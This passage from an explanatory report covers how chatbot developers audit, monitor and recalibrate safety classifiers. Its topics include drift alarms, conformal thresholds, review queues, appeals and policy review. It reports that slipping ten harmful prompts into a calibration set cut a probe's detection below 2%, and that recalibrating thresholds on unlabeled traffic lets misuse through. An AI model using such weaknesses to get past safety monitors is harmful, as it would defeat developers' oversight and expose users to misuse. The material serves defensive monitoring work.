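How much of the 300 is due to traffic depends on the classifier. The new traffic adds 150 false positives with the old classifier but 200 with the new one, which seems to be especially sensitive to whatever users have begun to write. Taking the average of the two gives this split:

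| Cause | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Traffic | +175 |
| Classifier | +125 |
| Guidelines | −80 |
| Recorded rise | +220 |

These parts are less certain than the totals. If the audit measures each rate to within 7%, the difference between 500 and 650 could be off by almost 60 in either direction. Comparisons of two classifiers on the same traffic are more precise, because reviewers give one label to each session that both classifiers flag, and any errors in those labels cancel out in the difference.

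Reviewers may also have changed how they apply the same guidelines. To check this, the developer has them use the previous year's guidelines to relabel sessions from the reference sample that reviewers labeled a year earlier. If reviewers upheld 20% of the flags on a set of harmless sessions the first time and uphold 30% now, they are applying the guidelines more broadly. Language models can help because a developer that runs its own labeling model can keep the old version. Dobi and colleagues keep the model version fixed where they can, record which prompt and policy produced each label, and periodically relabel old items so that measurements stay comparable over time. When Pinterest updates the risk score it uses for sampling, the team also runs the old one and checks that the two estimates agree.

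The old and new traffic should come from the same time of year. Otherwise, a difference between them may only reflect a seasonal change in users, such as students returning between July and October.

#### Limits on storing and reading conversations

Privacy commitments most restrict the parts of this design that need old traffic. For example, Anthropic's 30-day limit on stored traffic largely rules out keeping a reference sample of real sessions. The company could still run the old and new classifiers side by side for a month before each change, and keep the counts and scores after deleting the text. Volunteers or paid testers could supply a permanent reference sample, though their requests might not resemble ordinary traffic.

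Random audits of unflagged sessions also mean that a stranger reads private conversations that nobody had reason to suspect. The false-positive rate depends almost entirely on flagged sessions, which reviewers may already read, so a developer whose privacy rules exclude unflagged sessions can still estimate false positives but has little way to measure recall. Pinterest labels content without user identities and stores it under access controls and time limits. That approach only partly works for chatbots, because a conversation may itself reveal who wrote it.

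### Alarms for drift

Full audits take a lot of work, so developers also need easier ways to tell when one is due. Many use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of scores by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. It reacts to any change in the scores, even far from the threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests of model updates, it caught 97% of the changes that at least doubled or halved the false-positive rate, but it also raised an alarm for 46% of the others. Estimating the false-positive rate at the threshold from stored harmless prompts caught 92% of the large changes and raised false alarms for only 10% of the others. A check based on AUROC caught 2% of the large changes.

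The same test can also miss an important change. If the false-positive rate doubles from 0.05% to 0.1% and no other scores move, the largest gap between the two distributions is only 0.05 percentage points. The test would need about 15 million scores from each period to detect this. Counting the harmless sessions above the threshold would reveal it with one million harmless sessions from each period, because the count would rise from about 500 to 1,000.

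Repeated testing causes false alarms of its own. A developer who runs a test with a 5% error rate every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. Sequential tests allow continuous checking without this problem. One kind works like a bet:

1. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the share of wrong flags has risen above its audited level of 62%.
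2. Each time a reviewer labels a random flag, the stake grows by 19% if the flag was wrong and shrinks by 31% if it was right. At a share of 62%, the bet is fair.
3. The alarm goes off when the stake reaches 20. If the share has not risen, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20.

If false positives double and correct flags stay the same, the share of wrong flags rises to 77%, and the stake typically reaches 20 after about 65 labels. But the share would also rise to 77% if misuse fell by half, so the developer has to estimate the number of false positives to learn which happened.

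*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) combines such bets with a model's predictions to reduce the number of human labels needed, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies a similar idea to deployed models. Both use some true labels to correct the predictions. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* reports that treating predictions as labels without this correction produced intervals that were narrow but in the wrong place.

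The labeler may also cause an alarm. When Pinterest's weekly figures jump, Dobi and colleagues relabel the same items and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting the change as real. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, they can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in the amount of violating content people see.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which tests controls on the tools that language models use, suggests measuring how far traffic has drifted and recalibrating only when the old threshold is about to exceed its permitted error rate. Recalibrating earlier made the system less useful without making it safer.

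### Repairs and the misuse they let through

#### Re-setting the threshold

Raising the threshold is the quickest fix. The service in the earlier example has a million sessions a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and scores that follow two bell curves. If harmless scores drift upward until the false-positive rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, raising the threshold to restore the old rate prevents about 1,000 false positives a day. It also lowers recall from 90% to 86%, so the classifier misses about 40 more harmful sessions a day.

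Detection can fall much further if harmful prompts get into the calibration set. Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 stored harmless prompts with harmful ones that scored very high. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is about the tenth-highest score, so those ten prompts raised it above the score of every harmless prompt. The probe then detected fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

Resetting the threshold on unlabeled traffic to keep the flag rate constant is also risky. When misuse rose from 1% to 5% of traffic in tests, this rule raised the threshold to offset the additional flags, which reduced recall to between 20% and 32%.

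#### Thresholds with guarantees

Conformal risk control replaces trial and error with a formula. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used it to set alarm thresholds for language models' answers. With n harmless calibration items, the developer chooses the loosest threshold for which

(number of items flagged + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target rate

For a target false-positive rate of 0.05% and 10,000 calibration items, the threshold can flag at most four of the items. With fewer than 1,999 items, no threshold qualifies. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the false-positive rate at any particular threshold may exceed the target.

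A stricter version limits the chance of choosing a threshold whose false-positive rate exceeds the target. Gao gives the minimum number of independent harmless items as log δ ÷ log(1 − α), where α is the target rate and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With δ at 5%, a 5% target requires 59 items and a 0.05% target requires about 5,990. With only the minimum number of items, the threshold must be the highest harmless score, so recall may be low. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent items, too few even for a 10% target, so the method set no threshold.

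Both guarantees hold only if the calibration items represent future traffic. In another of Gao's tests, thresholds intended for a 10% rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* states that its guarantee does not extend to tools missing from the calibration data. For a chatbot, the guarantee therefore no longer holds when users or models change, even though the developer most needs it then.

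A limit on false positives also doesn't limit misses. Schirmer and colleagues limited false positives on two collections of harmful conversations. Their monitors caught nearly all the harmful cases in one collection but fewer than 80% in the other, where they relied on a general-purpose safety classifier. They could limit misses instead, but then the number of false positives depends on the classifier.

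#### Known items in the review queue

A developer can mix sessions with known answers into reviewers' queues and tell reviewers afterwards whether they were right. The results show how often reviewers wrongly uphold flags. The feedback may also keep their standards steady, since feedback stopped people from widening the category in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. One reviewer's results are too uncertain to act on. If a reviewer wrongly upholds flags on 15% of 40 known harmless sessions, the 95% interval for their error rate is about 4% to 26%, compared with about 12.5% to 17.5% for a team with the same result across 800 sessions.

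If known items take up 5% of a fixed workload of 1,899 reviews a day, reviewers examine 95 fewer real flags, including 45 harmful sessions at a precision of 47%. Feedback may add to this loss by making reviewers too reluctant to report rare cases. The developer can probably counteract this by including a higher share of clear misuse among the known items than in the queue, and can check whether it worked by counting how many of those misuse items reviewers miss.

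#### Appeals

Appeals correct some wrong bans but let some attackers back in. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bans are wrong and the other 900 are of attackers. Half of the wrongly banned users and 5% of the attackers appeal, and reviewers accept 80% of the appeals from innocent users and 10% of those from attackers. The developer then restores 40 innocent users and four or five attackers, leaving 60 innocent users banned.

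Successful appeals are also a poor training set because they come from people who knew they could appeal and thought it worth the trouble. A user who has a single request refused usually just rewords it. If the developer retrains only on successful appeals, the classifier will mainly learn to avoid wrongly flagging the kinds of users who appeal.

#### Scheduled policy review

If most wrong flags result from a rule that is too broad, a better classifier won't help. The developer can test a narrower rule on sessions it has already labeled. In the audit, reviewers found 310 harmless and 190 harmful sessions among 500 flagged sessions. Suppose a proposed rule would clear 250 of the harmless sessions but also 19 of the harmful ones. Each labeled session represents 16 sessions, so each month the new rule would prevent 4,000 false positives but allow 304 harmful sessions that the old rule prohibited.

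Under the new rule, those 304 sessions no longer count as misses, so measured recall might not fall. The developer should therefore also record the loss in recall under the old rule, and ask experts whether the newly permitted sessions could cause harm. Fixed review dates make the developer less likely to change the policy because of a single incident or a week of complaints. They also separate guideline changes from classifier updates, which makes the effect of each easier to measure.
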